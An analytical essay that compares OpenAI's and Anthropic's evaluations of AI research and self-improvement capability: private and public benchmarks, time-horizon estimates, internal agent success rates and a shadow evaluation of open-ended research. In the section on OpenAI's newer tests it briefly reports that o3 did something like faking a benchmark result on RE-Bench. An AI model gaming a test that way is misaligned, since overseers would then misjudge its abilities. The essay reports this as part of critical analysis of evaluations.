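Earlier scores are harder to use. OpenAI suspects that o3-mini did badly because it followed instructions poorly and was confused about the format for specifying tools, so some of the improvement from o3-mini to o3 may have little to do with engineering skill. OpenAI copied the o1 and GPT-4o scores from older cards, which predate its fix for faulty grading on a minority of the tasks. It estimated that the fix might add 1 to 5 points to these scores, which it considered insignificant. Five points would matter little to a model at 44%, but in log-odds a rise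 from 10% to 15% is more than twice as large as a rise from 44% to 49%.

A model can't look up the answers because the code is private, and OpenAI turns off web browsing during the test so that its code doesn't leak. In describing the test, OpenAI doesn't say whether the models saw the same repositories in training. Hidden tests also don't check whether a change is good enough to use. If OpenAI's engineers were as strict as the maintainers in METR's study, they would find about 22% of o3's changes usable, compared with its score of 44%.

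### Bottleneck problems

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) added a much harder private test, OpenAI-Proof Q&A. It contains 20 problems from the company's research and engineering, each of which took a team more than a day to solve and delayed a major project by at least a day. Some influenced the outcome of large training runs and launches. A model receives the code and files from the original run and has to explain what went wrong. Typical problems are subtle bugs, unexplained losses of performance and strange training metrics.

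GPT-5 had the best score, 2%. Each problem is worth five percentage points, so a single pass through the 20 problems can't produce 2% unless the grader gives partial credit. OpenAI probably averaged several passes, with GPT-5 solving an average of 0.4 problems per pass. A later record of 8.33% corresponds to about 1.7 problems. Averaging more passes makes the score steadier, but the test still has only 20 problems.

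### The scores from card to card

The table gives a percentage where OpenAI's text states one, and otherwise the ranking it describes. A dash means the test is not among the self-improvement tests in that card. GPT-5 means OpenAI's gpt-5-thinking. Codex models are versions optimised for programming, and ChatGPT agent is an OpenAI system that works with a browser and other tools.

| Model and card | Pull requests (private) | Bottleneck problems (private) | MLE-bench | PaperBench | SWE-Lancer |
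|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1, as listed in the o3 card | Below o3; older grading | – | – | 23%; 20 papers | Best on management tasks ($137,125); original dataset |
| o3, April 2025 | 44% | – | – | 18%; 20 papers | 55% of coding tasks; helpful-only version with browsing, corrected dataset |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | Best so far | 2%, best so far | Below ChatGPT agent (9%); 30 competitions | Best so far; 10 papers | Below ChatGPT agent; coding tasks only |
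| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, as listed in the GPT-5.2-Codex card | No ranking in the text | Level with GPT-5.2-Codex | Above GPT-5.2-Codex; 30 competitions | Below GPT-5.2-Codex; 10 papers | – |
| GPT-5.2-Codex, December 2025 | Level with GPT-5.2 Thinking | 8.33% | Above GPT-5, below GPT-5.1-Codex-Max; 30 competitions | Best so far; 10 papers | – |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking, March 2026 | Monorepo-Bench instead: slightly above comparison models | Below GPT-5.2-Codex | Significantly above comparison models; 30 competitions | – | – |
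| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | Monorepo-Bench: slightly above comparison models | Below GPT-5.3-Codex (5.8%) | Above GPT-5.4 Thinking; 30 competitions | – | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, July 2026 | Dropped as it became saturated | Dropped because some problems were unsolvable | MLE-Bench Revised instead | – | – |

The table ends with GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable of three GPT-5.6 models, because OpenAI had replaced both private tests by then. The 8.33% figure for GPT-5.2-Codex comes from the GPT-5.4 card, because in December OpenAI had said only that the model was level with its predecessor.

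Readers also need to note which version of a card they are using. The original o3 card gives the maximum SWE-Lancer payout as $500,800, which OpenAI lowered when it corrected the dataset. OpenAI also changed the alignment section of a newer card, the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), six days after publishing it on 3 September.

### Where the rankings disagree

In April 2025 the pull-request test ranked o3 first, o4-mini second and o1 lower. PaperBench ranked o4-mini first and o3 last of the three. If both tests measured the same skill equally well, o3 should have ranked about the same on both.

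The disagreement could still be partly chance, because PaperBench has only 20 papers. Its rubrics have thousands of items, but these add less precision than their number suggests, because items from the same paper tend to pass or fail together, for instance when a model never gets the code to run. If a model's score typically varies by 15 points from paper to paper, the difference between two models would have a 95% margin of error of about 9 points, and o3 was only 5 or 6 points behind the others. All three models worked on the same papers, which should narrow the margin somewhat.

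SWE-Lancer ranked the models in a third order. On its management tasks, o1 earned the most and o4-mini earned at most $14,250. OpenAI originally said that o4-mini often misdiagnosed the bug and so chose the wrong proposal. After correcting the dataset in July, OpenAI instead reported that the o4-mini models didn't follow the submission format, and suggested that further elicitation might raise their scores. The later explanation largely attributes the low scores to how OpenAI ran the test rather than to weak engineering. An outsider who had compared o4-mini's private score with the April result would therefore have looked for the wrong cause.

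The August results agree better. GPT-5 led on pull requests, bottleneck problems and PaperBench, but ChatGPT agent beat it on MLE-bench and on SWE-Lancer's coding tasks, perhaps partly because of its tools. It is unclear which harness the models used, because from August onward OpenAI describes ChatGPT agent as the system that edits the files in the pull-request test. The same sentence appears in December's card for GPT-5.2-Codex, so OpenAI may have copied it from an earlier card.

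In December, OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (2025) put GPT-5.2-Codex above GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on PaperBench, below it on MLE-bench, and level with it on the bottleneck problems. PaperBench and MLE-bench are both public, so no private test could have matched both public rankings. The task counts are again too small to settle much. With 30 competitions on MLE-bench, the difference between two models has a margin of error of about 15 points when both score near 10%, and about 25 points near 50%. With ten papers and the same assumption as before, the margin on PaperBench is about 13 points. OpenAI's text doesn't give the score differences, so readers would need to find them in the charts to judge whether either ranking is real.

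By the spring of 2026, progress varied from test to test. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.4 Thinking did "significantly better" than comparison models on MLE-bench but only slightly better on Monorepo-Bench, a new test of pull requests. It scored below GPT-5.2-Codex on the bottleneck problems. In April, GPT-5.5 also improved on MLE-bench, improved slightly on Monorepo-Bench and scored below an older model on the bottleneck problems.

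A ceiling effect can explain the slow progress on Monorepo-Bench, which OpenAI described in July as becoming saturated. In log-odds, the models might have improved as much on it as on MLE-bench. The slow progress on the bottleneck test needs a different explanation, since scores there were far below 100%.

### From o3 to GPT-5

The best numerical check is the step from o3 to GPT-5, because several public measures covered both models and the private pull-request test kept its name and method. METR originally estimated that the 50% horizon rose from about 90 to about 135 minutes, and later revised this to a rise from 121 to 214 minutes. The pull-request score also rose. OpenAI wrote that GPT-5 had the highest score and showed "modest improvement" across all its self-improvement tests, but its text gives no percentage.

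Under the earlier assumption about task length, a horizon that grows by half adds 0.35 to the log-odds, so readers should have expected the pull-request score to rise from 44% to 53%. METR's revised figures imply a larger increase in the horizon, and so an expected score of 56%.

SWE-bench Verified gives a separate prediction of the pull-request score. Its tasks resemble OpenAI's because in both, a model changes an existing codebase and hidden tests check the result. On SWE-bench Verified, o3 scored 71% and GPT-5 scored 74.9% in OpenAI's launch announcement. If both tests have the same slope, the prediction is 49%. If faulty tasks capped SWE-bench Verified scores at 84%, GPT-5's gain was larger than it looked and the prediction rises to 54%.

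All four predictions lie between 49% and 56%, a rise of 5 to 12 points. That could fairly be called modest, so OpenAI's description is consistent with the public results, but it doesn't strongly confirm them. Even if the private score had not risen at all, it would have fallen 9 to 12 points short of METR's trend, and a gap that size would count as a mismatch only on a suite of at least 130 to 240 tasks, roughly. Running both models on the same tasks would reduce the number of tasks needed.

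METR's estimates are also uncertain. Its original 95% interval for GPT-5 ran from 65 minutes to four and a half hours, which includes o3's estimate of an hour and a half. The SWE-bench Verified scores also came from different setups, since o3's came from a helpful-only version and GPT-5's 74.9% came from the default verbosity setting. For the safety tests in the card, including the pull-request test, OpenAI set verbosity higher than customers could, and it warned that this setting can change scores.

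A longer comparison, from o3 in April 2025 to the models of mid-2026, gives a similar result. METR's estimated time horizon rose from 121 minutes for o3 to at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. By the same formula, a model with a horizon of at least 16 hours should score about 82% or higher on the old pull-request test. This is consistent with OpenAI's report that Monorepo-Bench was becoming saturated. The check is rough, because Claude is another company's model and Monorepo-Bench may be easier or harder than the test it replaced.

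### Why the bottleneck scores stayed low

The bottleneck test fits the public trend much less well. If each problem would take one person eight hours, GPT-5 should have solved about 25% of them, based on METR's original horizon of two and a quarter hours. A model with that success rate would fail all 20 problems only about once in 300 tries, so GPT-5's score of 2% looks too low.

But a problem that takes a team one day may involve several person-days of work. If three people spent eight hours each, the expected score falls to about 12%, and a model with that expected score would fail all 20 problems about once in 13 tries. A score of 2% would then be low but not remarkable. OpenAI doesn't publish how many people worked on each problem, so readers can't tell which estimate applies.

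By April 2026, even this generous assumption no longer helped explain the low scores. METR had measured a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which would correspond to a success rate of roughly 35% on problems that need 24 hours of work. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.3-Codex scored 5.8%, the highest of the three models it compared, which included GPT-5.5. If GPT-5.5 had a horizon near 12 hours, it solved far fewer of these problems than the public trend predicts.

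Three months later, OpenAI partly explained the low score. It had reviewed the test and found that some problems were "not solvable under test conditions", which made the overall results harder to interpret. OpenAI had found the same kind of fault in SWE-bench Verified, where it also lowered scores. OpenAI didn't say how many problems were unsolvable. Unsolvable problems alone would explain the drop from an expected 35% to 5.8% only if they made up about 17 of the 20, which is more than "some" suggests.

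The way OpenAI chose the problems probably accounts for much of the rest. A problem can take a day to solve because it requires many ordinary steps, or because its cause is so obscure that experts keep looking in the wrong place. OpenAI selected problems that had stumped its own teams, so many were probably of the second kind. METR's horizon predicts success from the time people need, so it will overestimate success on problems that are unusually hard for their length.

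Another private test supports this reading. In April 2026, OpenAI tested models on 41 real bugs from its research experiments. Experienced researchers had taken hours to days to solve them. GPT-5.5 had a median score of 50.5%, compared with at most 5.8% on the bottleneck problems. Both tests require a model to search code and experiment data for the cause of a failure, so a general inability to debug research can't explain the low bottleneck score. The debugging problems were probably easier, and the two tests may also have been graded differently.

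The fault matters because OpenAI cited its self-improvement tests, including this one, in the cards for GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 as evidence that the models did not reach the High threshold. The unsolvable problems made the models look less capable than they were. OpenAI's conclusion may well have been correct, since other results supported it and a 50.5% score on research bugs still means many failures. But the score below 6% was weaker evidence for that conclusion than it seemed.

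### The same benchmark under different conditions

OpenAI's public scores also need checking, as the MLE-bench results show. In the GPT-5 card, the best model, ChatGPT agent, won at least a bronze medal in 9% of competitions, while o1-preview did so in 16.9% in the original study of the benchmark. It would be surprising if OpenAI's newer systems were only about half as good at building machine-learning models.

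One difference is that the original study used all 75 competitions, while the card covers 30 that OpenAI considered especially interesting and diverse, chosen from those with less than 50 GB of data and a limit of less than 10 hours. With only 30 competitions, the 95% interval around a score of 9% runs from about 3% to 24%, so the choice of competitions could account for the whole gap. The gap would be even easier to explain if OpenAI picked harder ones.

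The harness may have changed as well. In the GPT-5 card, OpenAI describes giving the agent a virtual environment, a graphics chip, and the data and instructions from Kaggle, but doesn't mention AIDE, the framework o1-preview ran in. A better model could score lower in a more general harness. Running o1-preview on the 30 competitions, once with AIDE and once with the newer harness, would separate the two effects.

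The number of attempts can make the gap look even larger, since OpenAI's card allows for results from one attempt or several. Someone who compared o1-preview's score from eight attempts with the later 9% might wrongly conclude that OpenAI's models had become much worse.

From August 2025 to April 2026, OpenAI described the 30 competitions in the same words, which makes MLE-bench its steadiest public series in this period. The test conditions may still have changed, because the cards for GPT-5 and GPT-5.2-Codex mention 24 hours per competition and up to 100 hours in some experiments, while those for GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 don't mention a time limit. OpenAI also left out GPT-5.3-Codex because of infrastructure problems, so the cards don't show how much of the large gain at GPT-5.4 was already present in that earlier model.

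Between the o3 and GPT-5 tests, OpenAI cut PaperBench from 20 papers to the ten that needed less than 10 GB of external data, so readers can't subtract o3's 18% from GPT-5's score to find the improvement. OpenAI also ran GPT-5 with high reasoning effort and GPT-5.2-Codex with "Extra High", so some of the progress between those two models may come from longer reasoning.

The results in the original PaperBench study are closer to those in OpenAI's card. The study's best agent scored only two points below the card's result for o1. That agent ran on an Anthropic model, so the agreement doesn't verify o1's score, but it suggests that o3's 18% was not far outside the usual range.

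To check OpenAI's scores directly, an outside team would have to run the released model on the same papers or competitions, with the same number of attempts and a similar harness. It could not fully copy the settings for GPT-5, because customers can't use the highest verbosity. A higher outside score would not necessarily contradict OpenAI, which describes such results as likely lower bounds that a better harness could raise. A lower score would be harder to interpret, because it could come from a weaker harness or the missing settings.

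Private and public scores can also agree because weak elicitation lowered both, as would happen if OpenAI ran both tests with a harness that suits neither. Outsiders can't rerun the private test, but if they rerun the public one with better tools and the score rises a lot, that would be a reason to doubt the private score too.

### What OpenAI dropped, and why

OpenAI called its coding interview test saturated in April 2025 and left the questions out of the GPT-5 system card that August. Little was lost by dropping them, because o1 and o3 had both scored near the maximum, so the test couldn't show how later models differ. The questions were also too short to measure much about research ability.

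The removal of SWE-Lancer and PaperBench mattered more. SWE-Lancer is absent from the self-improvement tests for GPT-5.2-Codex. That model set a new record on PaperBench, but the benchmark was gone by the GPT-5.4 card, less than three months later. The self-improvement sections don't explain either decision. PaperBench had been the public benchmark closest to research in OpenAI's cards, so from March 2026 a reader could compare the private tests only with Kaggle competitions.

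OpenAI replaced OpenAI PRs with Monorepo-Bench in the same interval. The two tests work almost identically, but OpenAI says the new tasks come from "a large internal repository" and calls them software engineering and research engineering instead of machine-learning research. The new label better describes what such tests measure. The GPT-5.4 card doesn't state whether any old tasks remain, so a reader can't compare o3's 44% with the later scores without finding a model with scores on both tests.

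OpenAI removed Monorepo-Bench and the bottleneck problems in July 2026, citing saturation and unsolvable tasks, which are both good reasons to replace a test. One test had high scores and the other had very low ones, so the removals don't suggest that OpenAI was hiding only high or only low results. But if OpenAI retires tests as models master them, the remaining tests are always the ones on which models still fail, and a card can keep showing modest scores while the models improve quickly. Readers would notice the improvement only if OpenAI kept reporting some old tests or ran old models on the new ones.

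The new suite provides one such link, the research debugging test, which OpenAI kept from the GPT-5.5 card. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol and the smaller GPT-5.6 Terra improved "meaningfully" on it over GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4. It kept MLE-bench only in a revised form, which may have broken the steadiest public series of scores. The other tests include speeding up the training of a small language model and designing further training for an existing open-source one.

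One of the additions, KernelGen 1P, would be almost impossible for outsiders to repeat, because a model has to write fast kernels for hardware that OpenAI designed, and outsiders have neither the chips nor the tasks. RE-Bench's kernel problem, which runs on ordinary H100 chips, could serve as a public comparison. Both tests need protection against cheating. OpenAI's list of invalid shortcuts includes faking the benchmark result, and o3 did something similar on RE-Bench.

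## OpenAI's research-intern claim and the length of tasks its agents finish

OpenAI also measures how its agents perform in the company's everyday research, outside prepared test tasks. On 6 September 2026, it announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had reached its goal, set the previous autumn, of creating an "automated research intern". OpenAI uses the term for an AI system that can do clearly specified research work under human direction, including tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the research priorities, judge which results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up or deploy a system. OpenAI's next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

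The definition does not specify whether a researcher directing an agent may correct it along the way, or whether a system that "can" carry out a three-day task must succeed nine times in ten or only once. OpenAI wrote that its measurements show it has reached the goal, but it did not say which measurements it meant or what result would have counted as falling short.

Most of the published data measure how much researchers use agents. By mid-August, the median researcher was using more than $600 of model output a day at customer prices, and agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labor. Researchers also ran more experiments than at any time since tracking began in January 2025, though OpenAI notes that its computing power had grown too. These figures don't show how good the work was, because an agent that runs for eight hours and fails adds as much to the total running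 time as one that succeeds.

### How OpenAI measured success

The data on task success bear more directly on the claim. OpenAI used an AI agent, which it calls an agentic classifier, to label records of other agents' work from January to July and judge whether they had done what researchers asked. It grouped the tasks by the estimated time a person would need, so a "4–8 hour task" is one that would take a person that long, however long the agent ran.

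OpenAI counted only tasks whose true outcome it could find, and left out those where the classifier was unsure. It also dropped any point on its chart with fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users. These rules probably favour tasks with a clear result. Running a repaired training script shows whether the repair worked, but it can take months to find out whether an idea for an experiment was good.

Agents' success rates generally rose in several of the time bands, but over the last six months of the data, researchers still intervened at least once in more than half of the successful 4–8 hour tasks. This is the longest band mentioned in the text, so the text contains no success rate for tasks that take a few days, the length used to define the intern.

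### Checking Naam's 15 minutes

In *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (2026), the technology writer Ramez Naam read OpenAI's chart as showing an 80% time horizon of roughly 15 minutes on real research tasks without human help. METR's highest published 80% horizon, for another company's model, was 3 hours 6 minutes, about 12 times as long.

OpenAI's September text gives no success percentages, so Naam's figure depends on reading values off a chart. But the text does limit how high the unaided success rate could have been. If more than half of the successes in the 4–8 hour band involved help, agents finished fewer than half of these tasks alone, even if they eventually succeeded at every one. Under the earlier assumption that success falls from 50% to 20% when tasks become five times as long, it also rises from 50% to 80% when they are a fifth as long, so the unaided 80% horizon must have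 been below about 70 minutes.

Figures OpenAI published in November allow a closer check. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) dates the follow-up, also titled *Research acceleration*, to 18 November and gives success rates for two bands in March and October. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) confirms that these rates count tasks completed without human intervention.

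Two rates are enough to draw a line relating log-odds to the logarithm of task length. The estimates below place each band's rate at the band's midpoint on a logarithmic scale, which is 2 hours 50 minutes for the shorter tasks and 5 hours 40 minutes for the longer ones.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided success, 2–4 hour tasks | 23% | 46% |
| Unaided success, 4–8 hour tasks | 13% | 35% |
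| 50% horizon, estimated from the two rates | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| 80% horizon, estimated from the two rates | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

Naam's figure of 15 minutes falls between the two estimates of the 80% horizon, so OpenAI's later figures support his reading. This check is rough because both estimates are far shorter than the shortest tasks in the table. If the success rate in October had fallen with task length as steeply as it did in March, the October estimate would be 36 minutes instead of 16.

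The choice of line also affects the trend. Naam described progress on these tasks as flat, and the 80% estimates barely move, but they would nearly have tripled with the steeper line. The 50% horizon, which is more reliable because it lies closer to the data, doubled about every five months. METR's estimates for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.6, released six months apart, imply a doubling about every three and a half months. OpenAI's figures therefore started much lower than the public ones and grew somewhat more slowly.

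The low completion rate doesn't depend on extrapolation. A model with METR's 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes should complete about 81% of tasks in the 2–4 hour band and 70% of those in the 4–8 hour band. OpenAI's agents completed 46% and 35% in October, about 35 points less in both bands. Sampling error is a poor explanation for the gap, because even if the 46% came from only 50 sessions, the minimum for a point on the September chart, its margin of error would be about 14 points.

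### Why the internal figure is lower

Differences between the models explain little of the gap in October. The September data cover January to July, so they include older models, and OpenAI didn't break them down by model. But by October, OpenAI's researchers probably had models at least as capable as the one behind METR's figure. GPT-6 Astra came out in September with the top score on Epoch AI's capabilities index, and OpenAI released its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on the same day as the November report. A direct comparison would need a METR time horizon for one of these models, and METR's figure for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol is disputed.

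Both measures concern what agents can do without human help. But an OpenAI researcher may interrupt an agent that would have succeeded anyway, perhaps because she has changed her mind about what she wants, while nobody interrupts agents in METR's tests. If OpenAI counts every task with an intervention as one the agent didn't complete alone, its figures understate what agents could do if left to finish.

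If at least half of the successful 4–8 hour tasks in October involved an intervention, as in the earlier data, total success with and without help would be at least 70%, which is what METR's horizon predicts. Interventions could then explain the whole gap in this band, but only if none of them was necessary. That is unlikely, since OpenAI wrote that agents need significant steering to succeed. OpenAI could narrow the question by having researchers record whether they intervened to rescue the agent or to change the task.

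A stricter standard of success could also explain the gap between 80% and the 46% that OpenAI reported. In METR's study of pull requests, maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI solutions that passed automatic tests. The same strictness would reduce an 80% success rate to 40%, a little below OpenAI's figure. Random classifier errors can't explain the gap, because a classifier that mislabeled successes and failures equally often would have to be wrong more than half the time to make 80% look like 46%.

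It is unclear whether OpenAI's classifier is that strict, because the September post doesn't give the classifier's grading rules or error rate. The classifier may also be too lenient. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports, citing the November follow-up, that apparently finished work can contain mistakes that take people substantial effort to correct. If the classifier missed some of these mistakes, the true success rates are lower still. Researchers could settle this by grading a random sample of sessions by hand.

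Real tasks may be messier than METR's. A researcher's request can leave out what both sides already know, depend on code that other people are changing, or have no agreed point at which it is finished. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* lists the gap between clean and messy work among the four biggest unresolved questions in forecasting artificial general intelligence.

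OpenAI's success rates by kind of task show that length is only part of what makes its work hard. In its November report, OpenAI gives rates of 79% for monitoring training runs, 35% for launching them, and 25% for writing code for the systems that run finished models. The Russian report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) adds 72% for answering technical questions and 29% for building environments for training and testing models. Agents may do well at monitoring partly because a person watching a run spends much of the time waiting, so a long task can be easy.

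The published rates can't show how much of these differences is due to messiness, because the kinds of work also differ in length and in the skills they need. To measure that, OpenAI would have to rate its tasks for messiness and then compare tasks of the same kind and length.

The time estimates could also be wrong. METR timed people on its tasks, while OpenAI's bands are based on estimates. An estimate for someone who knows the code well would be shorter than the time an outsider needs, and an agent may know the code no better than an outsider. This would explain the whole gap in the 2–4 hour band only if a task that OpenAI estimates at three hours were as hard as one that METR puts at about 20 hours. Timing researchers on a few dozen of OpenAI's tasks would show how far off the estimates are.

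The effect of task choice on the success rate is less clear. Researchers who hand over only work they expect an agent to finish push the rate up, which would make the gap to METR's figure even harder to explain. But researchers also have good reason to try many tasks that will probably fail, which pulls the rate down. With a 46% chance of success on a task of nearly three hours, an agent saves its user time on average as long as describing the task and checking the result takes less than about 80 minutes.

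Researchers may also have changed which tasks they delegate over the year. Infobae notes OpenAI's warning that this may account for part of the improvement since March. In September, OpenAI reported that agents were doing more work in every category than in January, especially technical help and monitoring runs. These turned out in November to be two of the kinds of work at which agents succeed most often, so the changing mix of tasks probably raised the success rate.

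A change in the mix of tasks is unlikely to account for the whole rise from 23% to 46%. If agents had not improved at any kind of work, and the published success rates for each kind held for 2–4 hour tasks, 43% of all tasks in that band would have had to switch from the kind with the lowest rate to the kind with the highest. OpenAI could measure the effect by recalculating March's success rate with October's mix of tasks.

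Based on the published figures, chance and weaker models are therefore poor explanations for October's gap. The figures don't show how much of the gap comes from interventions, strict grading, messy work or wrong time estimates, and several of these may contribute together.

Agents with these success rates can still be valuable. Infobae reports that 27 of 28 researchers in an internal poll preferred the newest internal model to the help of a mid-career human engineer plus a model from 2024. The question closely resembles OpenAI's High threshold for self-improvement, which also uses a mid-career engineer for comparison. Taken at face value, the answers suggest that the models have reached or passed that level for nearly everyone polled. But the poll was small and asked about preferences, and a researcher may prefer an assistant that is always available and can work on ten things at once, even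 if it doesn't help the researcher get more done.

### A test on unpublished research questions

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes an outside team's test of something closer to a whole research project. The team took the central questions of two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, but not yet public. An agent worked on each question, and the paper's authors graded the result as if reviewing it for the conference. The team calls this a shadow evaluation. The agents couldn't have memorized the findings or found them online, and the graders had spent months on the same question.

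One question, from researchers at the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere, was about the personas that language models adopt and how far people can control them. The other, from a group at the University of Toronto, asked for a way to detect when a model that works on tables is given data that differ from its training data. The authors wrote the questions without hinting at promising approaches and helped set budgets large enough for a serious attempt.

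Both agents ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 in a general-purpose harness called OpenClaw. Each had six days, $3,000 of credit for running the model, further credit for graphics chips, its own computer and access to the web. Each could also start subagents and send drafts to several AI reviewing tools. People intervened three times: to fix a bug in the harness, to extend the five-day deadline by 24 hours, and to ask for a more readable version of the papers.

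The authors rejected both papers. On a scale from 1 to 6, the paper on personas got a 2 and the one on tables got a 1. David Africa, one of the graders, called the experiments "bizarre, and hard to understand". Viet Nguyen, who graded the other paper, objected that the agent had tried a few signals from inside the model, found that none worked, and concluded that none could.

Kirgis and colleagues found that the agents reviewed the literature, repaired their computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments without help, so the failures had little to do with engineering. The agents' first hypotheses resembled those of the human authors, but the agents dropped them after small, weak tests. The agent working on personas had planned to spend 36 to 48 hours comparing three methods, but it got some positive results from the first and stopped exploring after five hours. A later experiment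 overturned its main claim.

The AI reviewers raised many of the objections that the human graders later made. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of redesigning the experiments. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent, even though their AI reviewers still recommended rejection.

The team repeated one of the two experiments with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own harness, to test whether the model or the harness had caused the failures. With the same time and model budget, it saw nearly all the same failures. This makes a fault specific to Claude or OpenClaw a less likely explanation, but it was a single run on one question.

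Two questions are too few to establish a success rate, since an agent that succeeds on half of all such questions would fail both a quarter of the time. The graders also knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach to the problem. The team released the reviews so that others can judge for themselves. It also reports in its essay *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* that it spent over a hundred hours on the agents' logs, which is more scrutiny than a benchmark run usually gets.

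The rejections don't contradict OpenAI's claim about a research intern. OpenAI's intern works on well-defined tasks of up to a few days with a person in charge, while these agents worked alone on open questions that had taken people months. The engineering results fit the claim. The test is more relevant to OpenAI's 2028 goal of an automated researcher, for which it suggests that judgment was the main weakness of models in mid-2026.

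The test also can't decide between METR's horizons and OpenAI's lower figures. If a question takes three months of full-time work, a model with a 50% horizon of 16 hours should answer it about 5% of the time, under the same assumption about task length as before. Two failures would therefore be likely under either measure. Before seeing any results, twelve of the team's own collaborators gave a median chance of only 30% that a paper would earn at least a weak accept.

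In July, OpenAI advertised that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped with post-training a smaller model, Luna, and had saved researchers several weeks. (Post-training turns a model trained on large amounts of text into a usable assistant.) Kirgis and colleagues also noticed that the 81-page system card doesn't mention this. Helping to train another model is a direct example of what OpenAI's self-improvement tests are meant to predict, so the card left out relevant evidence that OpenAI had already used in its advertising.

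OpenAI announced the contribution itself, so the omission doesn't show that it hid anything. The claim is hard to compare with a time horizon. GPT-5.6 Sol might have saved those weeks on one long task or on hundreds of short ones, and only the long task would show that it can handle tasks of that length.

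## Training speed-ups at Anthropic, RE-Bench and the nanoGPT speedrun

Anthropic tests AI research capability mostly with optimisation tasks. A model receives a working program, tries to make it faster or more accurate, and gets a score for the improvement. In the best-known result, Claude Mythos Preview made training code run about 52 times as fast in April 2026. Public tests of similar work have produced much smaller gains. When METR ran agents on the nanoGPT speedrun, an open contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, the best ones cut the training time by 1% to 1.5%.

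These numbers seem to contradict each other, but whether they do depends largely on how well people had optimised each program before the model started.

### Anthropic's two suites

Anthropic built its tasks to check whether a model had reached AI R&D-4, its label for the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at the company. Failing the tasks rules this out, but a model that passes might still be unable to manage a week of loosely defined work.

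Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 lists six tasks in the first suite. In the kernels task, the model speeds up a low-level program, and in the language-model training task, it speeds up code that trains a small model. In the forecasting task, it has to predict a time series with lower error than an expert's model. In the quadruped task, the model has to train a controller for a four-legged body within a limited budget. In the text-based reinforcement learning task, it builds a harness that helps a much weaker model, Claude Haiku 3, do better at a text-based task. In the compiler task, the model has to write a compiler for an unusual new programming language, given only a specification and test cases.

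The second suite is closer to a researcher's daily work. Anthropic took its tasks from training materials for alignment research and from scaled-down versions of its researchers' past projects. A model can earn partial credit, and Anthropic combines the results into a weighted average. Anthropic set the threshold at 0.6, low enough to be confident that a model scoring below 0.6 had not reached AI R&D-4.

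The table shows the scores that Anthropic published with Mythos Preview in April 2026, along with the text-based reinforcement learning results from older cards. The human times are Anthropic's estimates.

| Task and measure | Human reference | Opus 4.5, November 2025 | Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Mythos Preview, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kernels, best speed-up | 4× in 1 hour, 200× in 8 hours, 300× in 40 hours | 252× | 190× (427× with an experimental harness) | 399× |
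| Forecasting, lowest error on the hard variant | 5.3 in 40 hours | 5.71 | 5.8 | 4.55 |
| Text-based reinforcement learning, best score | 0.9 in 8 hours | 0.975 | 0.975 | – |
| Language-model training, average speed-up | 4× in 4 to 8 hours | 16.5× | 34× | 51.9× |
| Quadruped control, best score | 12 in 4 hours | 19.5 | 21.0 | 30.9 |
| Novel compiler, complex tests passed | 90% in 40 hours | 69.4% | 65.8% | 77.2% |
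| Second suite, weighted average | 0.6 (no time given) | 0.604 | 0.612 | 0.65 |

Anthropic described the first suite as "saturated or close to saturated" in November 2025, when Opus 4.5 passed most of that suite's thresholds and narrowly passed the second suite's threshold. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 repeated this description in February and said the company was discontinuing the first suite. By April, Anthropic was reporting the scores only to compare Mythos Preview with older models, and it based its safety decision mainly on how the model performed in the company's own work.

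### Best runs and average runs

Anthropic's summaries are more positive than its scores. In April, it wrote that Mythos Preview exceeded the top human thresholds on all the tasks, but the model passed 77.2% of the complex compiler tests, short of the 90% threshold. In February, it reported marked improvements across the first suite for Opus 4.6. Under the standard harness, however, the model's best kernel was slower than its predecessor's. It also did slightly worse on the hard forecasting variant and the complex compiler tests, and tied on text-based reinforcement learning.

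Part of the reason may be that Anthropic runs each test 30 times and usually publishes the best result. If one attempt in twenty finds an exceptionally fast kernel, thirty attempts have a 79% chance of including at least one. The published figure would then usually reflect a lucky run, and a better model could score lower if it didn't get one. This may have happened with Opus 4.6, because Anthropic describes its kernel results over many samples as substantially better than those of earlier models. The training task is less affected because Anthropic publishes the average.

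The harness also affects the kernel scores. An experimental harness raised Opus 4.6's score from 190× to 427×, more than Mythos Preview achieved two months later with the standard one. An outsider who mixed the two kinds of score could conclude that Anthropic's models had got worse. Anthropic also discovered that its tests had limited models to a context of 200,000 tokens (units of text), even if they could handle a million. It reran the tests for Opus 4.6. Nobody outside the company could have found the error if Anthropic hadn't disclosed it.

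Progress also varied between the suites. From Opus 4.5 to Mythos Preview, the average speed-up on the training task more than tripled, while the second suite's score rose by less than five points, so progress would have looked slow from the second score alone. The record is less certain for older models. *Primers • Claude 4*, a secondary summary of Anthropic's results, gives Claude Opus 4 a score of 0.355 on the second suite, below the 0.440 of the older Claude Sonnet 3.7. If those figures are right, most of the rise on that suite came between May and November 2025.

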